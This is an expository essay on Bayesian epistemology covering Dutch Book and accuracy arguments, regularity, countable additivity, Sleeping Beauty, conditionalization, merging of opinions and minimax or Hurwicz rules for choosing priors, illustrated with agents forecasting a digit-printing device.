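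The post also covers agents who violate regularity without giving any proposition a credence of 0. Suppose someone is as confident that tomorrow will be rainy as that it will be rainy and hot, and has no opinion about "rainy but not hot". Her credences imply that a rainy day that isn't hot has probability 0. She will sell a £10 ticket on rain and buy a £10 ticket on rain and heat at the same price. The bets cancel out unless the day is rainy but not hot, in which case she loses £10. The post's theorem shows that a bookmaker can always construct such a set of bets against credences that no regular function could extend.

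A regular, coherent agent is safe from these bets if there are finitely many of them. Bets at its own prices have an expected gain of exactly zero. If a finite set of them could lose and could never gain, the agent would give the possible loss positive credence, so the expected gain would be negative.

The accuracy theorem gives no such argument for regularity, because its converse covers irregular functions too. Take the agent that is certain the eleventh print will be a 0. Its total penalty for that print is 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. If it changed its credences to 0.01 in a 1 and 0.99 in a 0, the penalties would be 0.0002 and 1.96. It would do better if wrong but slightly worse if right, so neither pair of credences dominates the other. Refusing to give away a ticket, by contrast, costs the agent nothing if it is right. (Under the logarithmic score, a credence of 0 in a truth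 has an infinite penalty. That is a good reason to be careful, but the certain agent still scores better than anyone else if it is right, so nothing dominates it.)

*Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) shows how someone can accept the ordinary Dutch Book argument and reject this one. The ordinary argument needs only the assumption that an agent will trade at prices strictly better than its fair price, since the bookmaker can sell the rain and no-rain tickets for 59 cents instead of 60 and still make 18 cents. That assumption leaves open what the agent does at exactly its fair price. The agent with credence 0 then has to sell its ticket only at prices above zero, and if it gets even one cent, it can gain as well as lose. At a price of exactly zero, where its credences leave it indifferent, it can refuse to sell because a 1 is still possible. A designer could add that rule to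 a program without changing any of its credences.

Even if regularity is required, it excludes very little when there are finitely many possibilities. The agent that was certain of a switch after ten 1s could satisfy it by lowering that credence to 0.999999999 and distributing the rest as the fixed-odds agent does, and it would still make almost the same predictions.

The requirement also depends on which possibilities count as open. The M-Phi post mentions logical, metaphysical and epistemic possibility, each of which gives a different norm. Easwaran uses the possibilities that the agent hasn't ruled out. On his reading, a program doesn't violate regularity by ignoring a switch that its designer never included among its possibilities.

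### Regularity without end

All three example agents are regular about any finite number of prints, but none is regular if the device runs forever. The frequency learner's credence in an unbroken run of $n$ 1s is $1/(n+1)$, so its credence that the device will print 1s forever must be smaller than every positive fraction. If credences are real numbers, that credence must be 0.

No prior avoids such zeros. At most nine infinite sequences can have a credence above 1/10, at most ninety-nine can have one above 1/100, and so on. One could therefore list all the sequences with positive credence, but Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every infinite sequence of 1s and 0s.

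Easwaran gives a more familiar case, a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The credence that its centre lands exactly on the vertical line through the middle must be less than $1/n$ for every $n$, because the line lies inside a strip that covers only $1/n$ of the board's area. Easwaran cites Hájek's point that a theory of credence should cover this case if a rational agent could take it seriously, even though real darts may not have infinitely precise centres. Hájek separately attacks regularity in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012), where he answers defences of the norm and then argues that it conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action.

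David Lewis wanted regularity for the initial prior in particular. He argued that an agent that started with credence 0 in a proposition, and updated by conditionalization, would never believe it, whatever the evidence. After a million 1s, for example, the frequency learner is almost certain that the next print will be a 1, but its credence that the device will always print 1s is still 0. If it had initially set aside a credence of 0.01 for that hypothesis, ninety-eight 1s would have raised it to 1/2.

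Easwaran replies that if an agent can learn propositions that had credence 0, then learning one can raise its credence in another. This requires not defining conditional credences by the ratio formula, which would mean dividing by zero. If the agent can't learn such propositions, he doesn't think it's stubborn to keep giving them low credences. The second half of this reply is hard to accept in the case of the device, because a million 1s in a row look like evidence that it will print 1s forever, even though nobody could ever observe that it does.

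Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to save regularity with infinitesimals, numbers that are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. But infinitesimals don't remove the stubbornness. Easwaran shows that an infinitesimal credence stays infinitesimal unless the agent learns something that itself had an infinitesimal credence, and the frequency learner doesn't give any finite run of prints a credence that low.

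Timothy Williamson argued that even infinitesimals can't make the credences regular. Let $p$ be the fixed-odds agent's credence that every print from the first onward will be a 1, and $q$ its credence that every print from the second onward will be. The first print has a 1/2 chance of being a 1, so $p = q/2$. But both propositions describe an endless run of independent prints with the same chances, so it seems that $p = q$, and then both must be 0. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, rejects the proof because it assumes that starting the run one print later makes no difference, which he argues is false for infinitesimals. Dropping that assumption saves regularity but requires treating two apparently identical experiments differently.

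### Infinitely many bets

Suppose an agent is sure that the device will print 1s for a while and then switch to 0s for good. It has no idea when, so it gives equal credence to every whole number as the length of the run. That credence must be 0. If it were 0.001, the credences in 1,001 different lengths would add up to more than 1, and any other positive real number leads to the same problem. Finite additivity allows a credence of 0 in each length, even though the agent has credence 1 that the run will have some length. The agent was meant to be open-minded about the length, but it is certain that the first million prints will all be 1s, because its credences in the shorter lengths add up to 0.

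Countable additivity forbids such a prior. It extends the addition rule to infinite lists of incompatible propositions that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the credence that some proposition on the list is true must equal the sum of the separate credences. Here each separate credence is 0, so they sum to 0, but the prior gives credence 1 to some proposition on the list being true.

In the Dutch Book argument for this rule, the agent gives away a dollar ticket on each possible length. Exactly one ticket must win, so the agent loses a dollar. Unlike the argument for regularity, this one still works if the bookmaker pays more than the fair price, such as 25 cents for the first ticket, 12.5 for the second, 6.25 for the third and so on. Each sale looks favourable to the agent, but it takes in only 50 cents in total and owes a dollar. Easwaran notes that no similar argument applies to an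 uncountable set of possibilities, such as the points on a dartboard, because uncountably many positive prices always have an infinite sum.

De Finetti and Savage both rejected countable additivity as a requirement of rationality. Countable additivity rules out equal credences over infinitely many lengths, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls at least acceptable when there is no reason to favour one length over another. A countably additive agent has to favour some lengths. If it is certain that a switch will come, it must be 99% confident that the switch will come within some finite number of prints. The encyclopedia adds that the betting loss from violating countable additivity is purely theoretical, since nobody can place and settle infinitely many bets.

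A bookmaker can, however, exploit the equal credences with two bets. Suppose the agent has this prior about each of two unconnected devices, and treats them alike. Its credence that the second will have the longer run is at most 1/2, so it will sell the bookmaker, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the second runs longer. Once the first device has switched, say after 37 prints, the agent is certain that the second will last longer, so it will buy the ticket back for 99 cents. It loses 49 cents, and would have lost the same amount whatever the length of the first device's run.

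Infinite books can also prove too much. Vann McGee showed that if there is no limit to how much an agent can value an outcome, and its credence isn't concentrated on finitely many possibilities, an infinite series of bets can guarantee it a loss even though each has a positive expected value. Take an agent with credence 1/2 that the run will have length one, 1/4 that it will have length two, 1/8 for three and so on. This prior is countably additive and gives no length a credence of 0. The agent accepts the following bets, and a bet for each later length built in the same way:

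| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 if the length is one | $3 if it is two | 25 cents |
| Second | $4 if the length is two | $9 if it is three | 12.5 cents |
| Third | $10 if the length is three | $21 if it is four | 6.25 cents |

The agent loses a dollar overall whatever the length. If the length is three, for example, the agent wins $9 and loses $10. A defender of countable additivity can answer by considering only sets of bets in which the total money changing hands stays below a fixed limit in every possible state. That condition excludes McGee's book but not the book against equal credences. So the case for countable additivity rests on a judgement about which infinite books matter. All three example agents satisfy countable additivity anyway.

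### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Some philosophers have used bets placed at different times to choose between coherent credences about one's own situation. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her on Monday only. If it lands tails, he wakes her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is, and the question is what her credence in heads should be. The same question arises for a program that runs once after heads and twice after tails, with no memory between runs.

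*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) compares two rules for setting Sleeping Beauty's credences. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she keeps the coin's ordinary odds and, within each outcome, treats herself as randomly chosen from the observers who exist there. She therefore gives credence 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she treats herself as randomly chosen from all the observers who might exist, so she gives 1/3 to each of the three possible wakings. Both sets of credences add up to 1.

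Christopher Hitchcock used a Dutch Book to argue for 1/3. Suppose Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 whenever she wakes. On Sunday a bookmaker sells her a $1.50 ticket that pays $3 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a $1 ticket that pays $2 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses $1.50 on the Sunday ticket and gains $1 on the other. If it lands tails, she gains $1.50 on the Sunday ticket and loses $1 on each of the other two, so she loses 50 cents either way.

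There is also a book against 1/3. The bookmaker sells Beauty a dollar ticket on heads for 50 cents on Sunday and buys it back on Monday for 33 cents, so she loses 17 cents. But he has to know it is Monday. If he made the offer at every waking, she would sell two tickets after tails and come out 16 cents ahead. Hitchcock thought that only the first book counted against Beauty's credences, because a bookmaker who went through the experiment with her could carry it out without knowing anything she didn't.

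Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb objected that betting odds and credences can come apart in such cases. The bookmaker in the first book sells the extra ticket only when it is certain to lose. Anyone would want better odds on an ordinary coin toss if a loss counted twice. Let the ticket pay a dollar on heads and let the buyer pay its price $x$ twice on tails. The price at which she breaks even on average satisfies

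$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x) - \tfrac{1}{2}(2x) = 0$$

so $x$ is 1/3, although her credence in heads is 1/2 throughout. Kai Draper and Joel Pust raised a related objection from evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about other things, including what she does at her other waking. If Beauty assumes that she will make the same choice on both days, she will refuse the heads tickets at $1 even with a credence of 1/2.

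Armstrong argues that Dutch Books can't decide between the two rules, since such arguments are compatible with different priors. He thinks that Hitchcock, and Rachael Briggs, who also defended the Self-Indication side with bets, made hidden assumptions about how much Beauty values what happens at her other wakings. His own example is a coupon that pays £1 on tails, which someone offers to Beauty each time she wakes. If she cares about the total amount of money, her expected gain at a price of $x$ is

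$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2(1 - x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x$$

and she should pay up to 67 pence. If she cares about the average gain per waking, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x = \tfrac{1}{2} - x$$

and she should pay up to 50. Both calculations use only the coin's ordinary odds, so she can settle the price without deciding what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

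Hitchcock's Dutch book shows that someone who pays for all her bets from one purse shouldn't buy heads tickets at even odds each time she wakes. But she can follow that advice with a credence of 1/2 by counting the loss after tails twice, so Armstrong seems right that the Dutch book doesn't refute the credence. He also concludes that ordinary probability is the wrong tool for these problems, but the failure of one betting argument doesn't require that conclusion.

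Measuring accuracy leads to the same split. If Beauty adds up her Brier penalties over all her wakings, a credence of 1/3 in heads has the lowest expected total. If she averages the penalties within each run of the experiment, the best credence is 1/2.

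## Does learning make the starting point unimportant?

A common answer to worries about priors is that their influence fades as agents learn. Agents who see enough of the same evidence should end up with much the same opinions, wherever they started. If so, permitting the switch-expecting agent's prior, as the theorems do, would do little harm. This answer relies on a rule for learning, usually conditionalization, and on a theorem about the opinions that rule produces in the long run.

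The probability axioms don't supply the rule, so an agent could have the frequency learner's credences today and the fixed-odds agent's tomorrow, and be coherent on both days.

### Betting against a plan

David Lewis devised a Dutch Book against agents that plan to update in some other way, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. Suppose an agent starts with the frequency learner's credences about the digit-printing device, but plans to have a credence of 1/2 that the second print will be a 1, whatever the first one is. Its initial credence in two 1s is 1/3 and its credence in a first 1 is 1/2, so after a first 1, conditionalization would take it to 2/3. Before the first print, a bookmaker sells it three tickets at prices that it considers fair:

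| Ticket pays | Price |
|---|---|
| $12 if the first two prints are both 1s | $4 |
| $8 if the first print is a 0 | $4 |
| $2 if the first print is a 1 | $1 |

The agent has spent $9. If the first print is a 0, the agent collects $8 and loses $1 overall. If the first print is a 1, it collects $2 and still holds the first ticket, which now pays $12 if the next print is a 1. The agent's new credence in that is 1/2, so it values the ticket at $6 and sells it back to the bookmaker at that price. This brings the total it has recovered to $8, so it again loses $1.

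The loss is the gap between the conditional credence and the planned one, times the credence in the evidence, times the stake:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \$12 = \$1$$

Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who plans to conditionalize is safe from such books.

The bookmaker needs to know the plan in advance, because he uses it to set the size of the third ticket. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that an agent with no plan, who simply finds itself at 1/2 after the first print, isn't open to this book. (A program can't count on that escape. Its updating rule is in its code, and anyone with a copy can run it on each possible first print.)

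The possible pieces of evidence also mustn't overlap. Dmitri Gallow showed that when they do, even conditionalizing can expose an agent to a sure loss. Suppose exactly one of three servers has failed, and an agent gives each a credence of 1/3. A monitor will report either "not the first" or "not the third", and both reports are true if the second server has failed. If the agent conditionalizes on the report's content, its credence in the second server rises to 1/2 either way. A bookmaker can therefore buy a dollar ticket on the second server from the agent for 33 cents and sell it back for 50 after the report. Miriam Schoenfield showed that the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on having received the report. Under that plan, if the monitor chooses at random when both reports are true, receiving "not the third" leaves the agent's credence in the second server at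 1/3 and raises its credence in the first to 2/3.

### The most accurate plan

In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) used accuracy to argue for conditionalization. Their updating plans assign a credence function to each thing the agent might learn. A plan's inaccuracy in a possible world is the inaccuracy of the credences the agent would end up with there. They proved that if the inaccuracy measure is strictly proper and the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap, the plans with the lowest expected inaccuracy according to the agent's own prior are exactly those that conditionalize.

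This is because the expected penalty splits into one part for each possible piece of evidence. Within each part, the prior gives the remaining possibilities the same relative weights as the conditional credences do, so by strict propriety those credences have the lowest expected penalty.

This argument uses the agent's own prior to compare plans. Under the frequency learner's prior, the credence that the second print will be a 1 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.22 if the agent conditionalizes on the first print and 0.25 if it stays at 1/2. Under the fixed-odds agent's prior, the expected penalty is 0.25 for staying at 1/2 and 0.28 for copying the frequency learner. So each agent expects a lower penalty from its own way of learning than from the other's.

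Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, ask why the agent's current credences should determine the plan. They also point out that an option with a low expected value may turn out well, so choosing it isn't inconsistent in the way that choosing a dominated option is. Some decision theorists also allow an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes instead of maximizing expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow found that a risk-sensitive version of the argument supports planning to update by a rule other than conditionalization.

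### Scoring the prior and the plan together

Pettigrew and Briggs avoid these problems by scoring the prior and the plan as a pair. The pair's penalty in a possible world is the prior's penalty plus the penalty of the credences that the plan would produce there. The argument doesn't use a prior to judge the pairs, because it depends on whether a rival pair has a lower penalty in every world.

For example, an agent about to look at a barometer has a credence of 0.5 in rain but plans to have a credence of 0.7 whatever the barometer shows. The table compares this pair of credence and plan with three others, counting only the credences in rain.

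| Credence before, then after | Total penalty if it rains | Total penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6, then 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, then 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The second pair dominates the first. Under conditionalization, the prior credence is an average of the planned credences, weighted by how likely the agent considers each piece of evidence. If every planned credence is 0.7, the prior must also be 0.7.

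The general theorem is that whenever a plan doesn't conditionalize on the prior, some coherent prior with a conditionalizing plan has a lower total penalty in every possible world. But the theorem rules out only the combination of prior and plan. The agent could keep its prior and change its plan to 0.5, keep its plan and start at 0.7, or change both. These options are the last three rows of the table, and nothing dominates any of them. Similarly, the agent that lost a dollar to Lewis's book could avoid the loss by adopting Laplace's rule, or by still predicting 1/2 but starting with the fixed-odds agent's prior. A designer who knows how a system should respond to data can use Yudkowsky's construction to work out its prior, but the theorem doesn't help the designer choose the responses.

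Nielsen (2021) showed in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization* that one part of the original theorem was false. Pettigrew and Briggs had claimed that nothing even weakly dominates a coherent prior with a conditionalizing plan. This can fail when the prior gives some possible evidence a credence of 0. For example, an agent might be certain that the device will print ten 1s and then only 0s. If it sees an eleventh 1, the ratio formula requires dividing by zero, so any response counts as conditionalizing, including becoming certain that the device really printed a 0. A plan that accepts the evidence is never less accurate than a plan with that response, and is sometimes more accurate.

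Nielsen fixes the claim by requiring the agent to be certain of whatever it learns. Nothing then even weakly dominates the pair. The requirement is modest, since an agent that has accepted the impossible eleventh 1 may still make any prediction about the twelfth.

All of this concerns plans, which agents don't always carry out. Pettigrew and Briggs imagine someone who buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning and sells them to a friend that afternoon for slightly less. She ends up with less money than if she had done neither, but she has only changed her mind, and they see nothing irrational in that. They believe their argument shows that an agent's earlier and later credences should fit together, but not that an agent with the earlier credences must go on to adopt the later ones.

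### Trusting a future self

Van Fraassen proposed a principle, called Reflection, about how an agent should regard its own future opinions. If $Cr_t$ is the agent's credence function at some later time $t$, then

$$Cr(A \mid Cr_t(A) = r) = r$$

If you suppose that tomorrow you will be 80% confident of rain, your current confidence in rain, given that supposition, should also be 80%. Van Fraassen showed that a bookmaker can offer anyone who violates this principle a series of bets over time that each seem fair to them when offered but together guarantee a loss.

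Many philosophers who accept other Dutch Book arguments reject the one for Reflection, because violating Reflection sometimes looks sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes William Talbott's example of a woman who had spaghetti last night and has it about one night in ten. In a year she will have forgotten last night's dinner, and her credence that it was spaghetti will be about 0.1, but that gives her no reason to doubt it today. David Christensen imagines someone who has just taken a drug that will convince him he can fly. He shouldn't defer to the opinion he will have in an hour.

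Rachael Briggs argues that the Dutch book against these people reveals self-doubt rather than inconsistency. The bets lose in every world where the agent has the credences in question, but they needn't lose in worlds where its credences are different. By contrast, the bets against a person who violates the probability axioms lose in every world. Simon Huttegger instead accepts Reflection as an ideal of consistency, but says that falling short of it may be the most rational option in bad circumstances. An agent that expects someone to retrain it on falsified records is in much the same position as Christensen's drug-taker.

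A weaker principle requires only that an agent's current credences be a weighted average of the credences it might have later. The agent with the barometer violates this principle, and Pettigrew proved a dominance theorem for it that applies even if the agent may become certain of something false. But this principle too is a condition on the relation between current and future credences, so an agent can satisfy it by changing either.

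Brian Hedden holds that what is rational for an agent now doesn't depend on its past attitudes. This view bears on updating as well as on Elga's two bets. He argues for it partly from puzzles about personal identity. If one person split into two, we should be able to say what each ought to believe without first working out which was the original. Programs often split in this way, because people copy them.

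If an agent has no reason to defer to its past credences, something else has to stop it from switching every morning between the frequency learner's opinions and the fixed-odds agent's. Hedden appeals to the uniqueness thesis, on which the agent should at each moment have the credences that the one rational prior gives on its total evidence. His view therefore makes the initial prior more important. Pettigrew and Briggs reply to sceptics like him that an agent has a reason to be consistent over time because accuracy over a lifetime is valuable, but they say they aren't sure how to settle the dispute.

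### When opinions merge

Suppose, then, that agents do conditionalize. The main result on whether they end up agreeing is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two countably additive initial priors over endless sequences of prints, and suppose that $Q$ gives credence 0 to everything to which $P$ gives credence 0. Then an agent with prior $Q$ is certain that, as the prints $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ come in,

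$$\sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n) \right| \to 0$$

The expression on the left is the largest difference between the two agents' credences in any proposition about the sequence, including propositions about the distant future. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if the condition holds in both directions, the conclusion holds under both agents' probabilities. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the two-way condition as agreement about "what events are possible".

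After ten 1s, for example, the switch-expecting agent and the frequency learner make almost opposite predictions about the next print. If the eleventh print is a 1, it rules out the switch. The switch-expecting agent is left with only the part of its prior that it had put on the frequency learner's view, so the two agents now agree about everything. Each gives a twelfth 1 a credence of 12/13.

If the eleventh print is a 0 and more 0s follow, the two agents' predictions about the next print also converge. After a million 0s, the frequency learner gives another 0 a credence of 1,000,001/1,000,012. But it is still certain that the device will print a 1 again some day, because it gives credence 0 to an endless run of 0s. The switch-expecting agent is almost certain that the device will never print a 1 again. So the frequency learner starts out certain that the two will merge, while the switch-expecting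 agent starts out with a credence of 0.1 that they will.

The frequency learner and the fixed-odds agent fail the condition in both directions. The fixed-odds agent is certain that the long-run share of 1s will be exactly 1/2, and the frequency learner gives that credence 0. If the device keeps printing 1s, they will never agree even about the next print. If half the prints are 1s, they will agree about the next print but never about the long run. Both agents give positive credence to every possible finite run of prints, so regularity about observations isn't enough to guarantee agreement.

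A small change to the fixed-odds agent's prior would make a large difference. If the agent had given the frequency learner's view a credence of 0.01, ten 1s would have raised that credence to about 0.48, and twenty 1s to above 0.99.

*Convergence of opinions* (2023) gives a betting version of the theorem. Unless two forecasters' predictions converge, someone can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against his forecasts. Suppose a gambler starts with a dollar. Before each print, he spends all his money on tickets at the fixed-odds agent's prices, dividing it between 1 and 0 in proportion to the frequency learner's credences. After ten 1s he has about $93. If the device instead prints fifty 1s and fifty 0s, he would have done better to bet by the fixed-odds agent's credences at the frequency learner's prices, which would have turned his dollar into about $8. Neither agent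 was open to a sure loss beforehand, so the gambler's winnings are evidence about the device but don't prove that the losing forecaster was incoherent.

### How long it takes

The merging theorem doesn't limit how long agreement can take. Suppose an agent is like the switch-expecting one but expects the switch after a million 1s. Its prior still meets the one-way condition. But after a million 1s, it will be almost certain that the next print is a 0, while the frequency learner will be almost certain that it is a 1. However much evidence two agents have seen, their priors can be chosen so that they disagree this much now and agree completely after one more print.

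In less contrived cases, the delay depends on how unlikely the agent first thought the truth was and how much each observation favours it. Suppose an agent gives a credence of one in a trillion to the hypothesis that the device always prints 1s, and the rest to the fixed-odds view. Each 1 doubles the odds in favour of the hypothesis, so after forty 1s the two are about equally likely. Suppose instead that the hypothesis is that each print has a 0.6 chance of being a 1, and that this is true. Each print then improves the hypothesis's odds by only about 2% on average. It typically takes about 1,370 prints for the two views to become equally likely, so an agent that has to act after a hundred will act largely on its prior.

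### Certain of its own success

A related theorem is about reaching the truth rather than agreement. Take any proposition about an endless sequence of prints. A countably additive agent that conditionalizes is certain that its credence in that proposition will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Belot, in *Bayesian Orgulity*, regards this as a liability for Bayesianism, since it makes a kind of arrogance rationally mandatory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

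His objection is easiest to see with a question that no finite number of prints can settle, such as whether the device will eventually print only 0s. Suppose an agent puts half its credence on the fixed-odds view and spreads the rest over every way the device could start before printing only 0s. A malicious engineer could have the device print 0s until the agent's credence that it will eventually print only 0s is above 0.9, then print an irregular mixture of 0s and 1s until that credence is below 0.1, and repeat this forever. The right answer would be no, because 1s keep appearing, but the agent would never settle on it. Yet the agent is certain from the start that this will not happen.

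Such sequences can begin with any finite run of prints, and they are typical by a standard topological notion of size. According to *Pride and probability*, success is typical in that sense for some simpler kinds of problem, but every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not.

Adam Elga replies in *Bayesian humility* that the argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity. For instance, an agent might have credence 1/2 that the device will print 1s for ever, and credence 1/2 that it will switch to 0s at some point, with equal credence in every possible number of 1s before the switch. Each particular number then has credence 0, so seeing more 1s doesn't count against a later switch, and the agent's credence in 1s for ever stays at 1/2 until it sees a 0. If the device never switches, the agent will never find out, and it gives that outcome a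 credence of 1/2. This agent is humble, but it has the same kind of prior that a bookmaker could exploit with two unconnected devices.

Other Bayesians can accept the certainty and point out that it's little evidence that the agent will reach the truth. The fixed-odds agent is certain that the long-run share of 1s is exactly 1/2, and the frequency learner is certain that it isn't. Neither will ever change its mind, so one of them will never reach the truth, though both are certain they will. The theorem describes what an agent must expect of itself, so it gives someone who doubts the agent's prior no reason to trust it.

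### Errors that evidence can't correct

All these results assume that the agents observe the same evidence forever and that their actions don't affect it. In many decisions, though, the evidence an agent gets depends on what it does. Suppose a second button on the device will either earn its owner $1 a day for 1,000 days or cause $9,000 of damage at once, and the only way to find out is to press it. An agent that wants to maximize its owner's expected gain should press the button if its credence in damage is below 0.1. An agent with a credence of 0.05 therefore presses it, while one with a credence of 0.2 never does. If the button is harmful, the first agent finds out only by causing the damage, and if it is harmless, the second agent forgoes the $1,000 and never learns of its mistake.

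Conditionalization can also make an error permanent, because a credence of 1 is as stubborn as the credences of 0 that worried Lewis. If a faulty camera misreads a 0 as a 1 and the agent becomes certain of the reading, later evidence of the fault won't change its mind. Richard Jeffrey's rule allows for doubtful evidence by averaging over what might have happened. If the frequency learner is only 90% confident that the first print was a 1, its credence that the second will be a 1 becomes

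$$0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.63$$

A designer who uses this rule still has to decide how far the agent should trust the camera.

An agent will never get direct evidence on some questions. Suppose the owner will scrap the device after a thousand prints, and two hypotheses agree about all thousand but disagree about what it would have printed next. An agent that conditionalizes and starts out nine times as confident in one hypothesis as in the other will still be nine times as confident in it when the device is scrapped. The same is true of rival accounts of an event that left no records, or rival predictions of a decision's effects ten thousand years from now. Other evidence may bear on such questions indirectly, but how strongly depends on conditional credences already in the agent's initial prior.

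## Can a stronger decision rule or symmetry pick out a prior?

Every coherent prior over finitely many propositions passes the dominance test. Some philosophers have applied stricter rules from decision theory to the choice of a prior, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Others have appealed to symmetry, arguing that an agent with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give both the same credence.

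### Deferring to unknown chances

Pettigrew's argument for the Principal Principle already goes a small step beyond dominance, because it rejects credences that some alternative beats in expectation under every possible chance function. In David Lewis's terms, the principle requires an agent with total evidence $E$ to satisfy

$$Cr(X \mid ch \text{ gives the chances}) = ch(X \mid E)$$

Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, describes an urn that holds either one green ball and three purple ones or three green and one purple. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. The credence functions that pass the test are exactly the weighted averages of the two possible chance functions. If the agent's credence in the mostly purple urn is $c$, drawing a green ball lowers it to

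$$\frac{c/4}{c/4 + 3(1-c)/4} = \frac{c}{3-2c}$$

An agent that starts with $c$ at 1/2 lowers it to 1/4 after the green ball, and its credence that the next ball will be green rises from 1/2 to 5/8. So deferring to the chances makes this agent learn from what it sees. But the principle allows any value of $c$. An agent that starts at 0.99 still has a credence of 0.97 in the mostly purple urn after the green ball, and a credence of only 0.26 that the next ball will be green.

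The principle also conflicts with Lewis's own theory of chance, on which the chances depend on the overall pattern of events. The true chance function may then give some probability to a pattern that would have made a different function true. Conditional on $ch$ being the true function, an agent's credence that it is true must be 1, but the principle requires that credence to equal the lower probability that $ch$ assigns. The agent can avoid the contradiction only by giving $ch$ a credence of 0 from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes weaker principles that avoid this problem, such as requiring an agent's credences to be a weighted average of the possible chance functions. These principles leave the choice of weights open too.

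### Minimizing the worst case

The minimax rule selects the option whose worst-case penalty is lowest. Suppose exactly one of three states is actual, and we add up the Brier penalties for the agent's credences in those three states alone. The table compares equal credences with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Actual state | Penalty for 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Penalty for 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.38 |
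| Second | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Third | 0.67 | 0.98 |

Minimax selects the even spread and rules out every other coherent prior. The even spread has the same penalty in every state. Because the measure is strictly proper, any other credence function has a higher penalty in at least one state, so its worst case is worse.

The proof needs a measure that treats all the states alike, which strict propriety doesn't guarantee. Levinstein's way of building such measures was to offer the agent dollar tickets on rain at random prices. Suppose that higher prices are likelier, in proportion to the price, so that a price of 80 cents is twice as likely as one of 40. The average losses for an agent with credence $x$ in rain are then

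$$\frac{1}{3} - x^2 + \frac{2x^3}{3} \text{ if it rains} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2x^3}{3} \text{ if it stays dry}$$

The first falls and the second grows as $x$ increases, and they are equal when $x^2 = 1/3$. The credence with the best worst case is therefore about 0.58.

Minimax is also an extreme rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires choosing £2 for certain over a gamble that pays £1 if the number of stars is even and £1,000,000 if it is odd.

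The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a milder rule, which gives the best case a weight $h$ and the worst case the remaining $1-h$. The credences 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then score

$$0.38h + 0.98(1-h)$$

which is lower than the even spread's 0.67 once $h$ is above about 0.52. Other priors beat the even spread sooner. With $h$ at 0.4, credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 score 0.660 against 0.667. In general, if there are $n$ states, the even spread is best only while $h$ is no more than $1/n$. Above that, the rule has the agent pick one state, give it credence $h$, and divide the rest equally.

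With many states, an agent needs very little optimism to abandon the even spread. The digit-printing device can produce 1,024 sequences of ten prints, so an agent that gives the best case even 1% of the weight must pick a favourite sequence and give it a credence of 0.01. If it picks ten 1s, then after nine 1s its credence in a tenth is 0.91, but after nine 0s its credence in a tenth 0 is still 1/2. If it picks nine 1s followed by a 0, then after nine 1s its credence in another 1 is 0.09. The rule allows any of the 1,024 sequences to be the favourite. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objected that the even spread makes learning from experience impossible, and that weighting the best and worst cases allows some learning but not the kind one would expect.

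### Permission to take risks

Pettigrew once used minimax to argue for the even spread, but he has since changed his mind. His later view draws on William James, who held that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims and that people may reasonably weigh them differently. Pettigrew now uses a generalized Hurwicz rule, which weights each case by its rank from best to worst. The weights add up to 1 and represent the agent's attitude to risk.

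Take weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three states. A prior has its lowest penalty in the state it considers likeliest, its next lowest in the second likeliest, and its highest in the least likely. Multiplying those penalties by the weights gives the penalty that an agent with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would expect. By strict propriety, the total is lowest when the prior's credences are also 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It doesn't matter which state gets which credence, so, as *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* points out, six priors are permissible for someone with these weights. (If a later weight is larger than an earlier one, the agent may have to average them. Weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 lead to credences of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6.)

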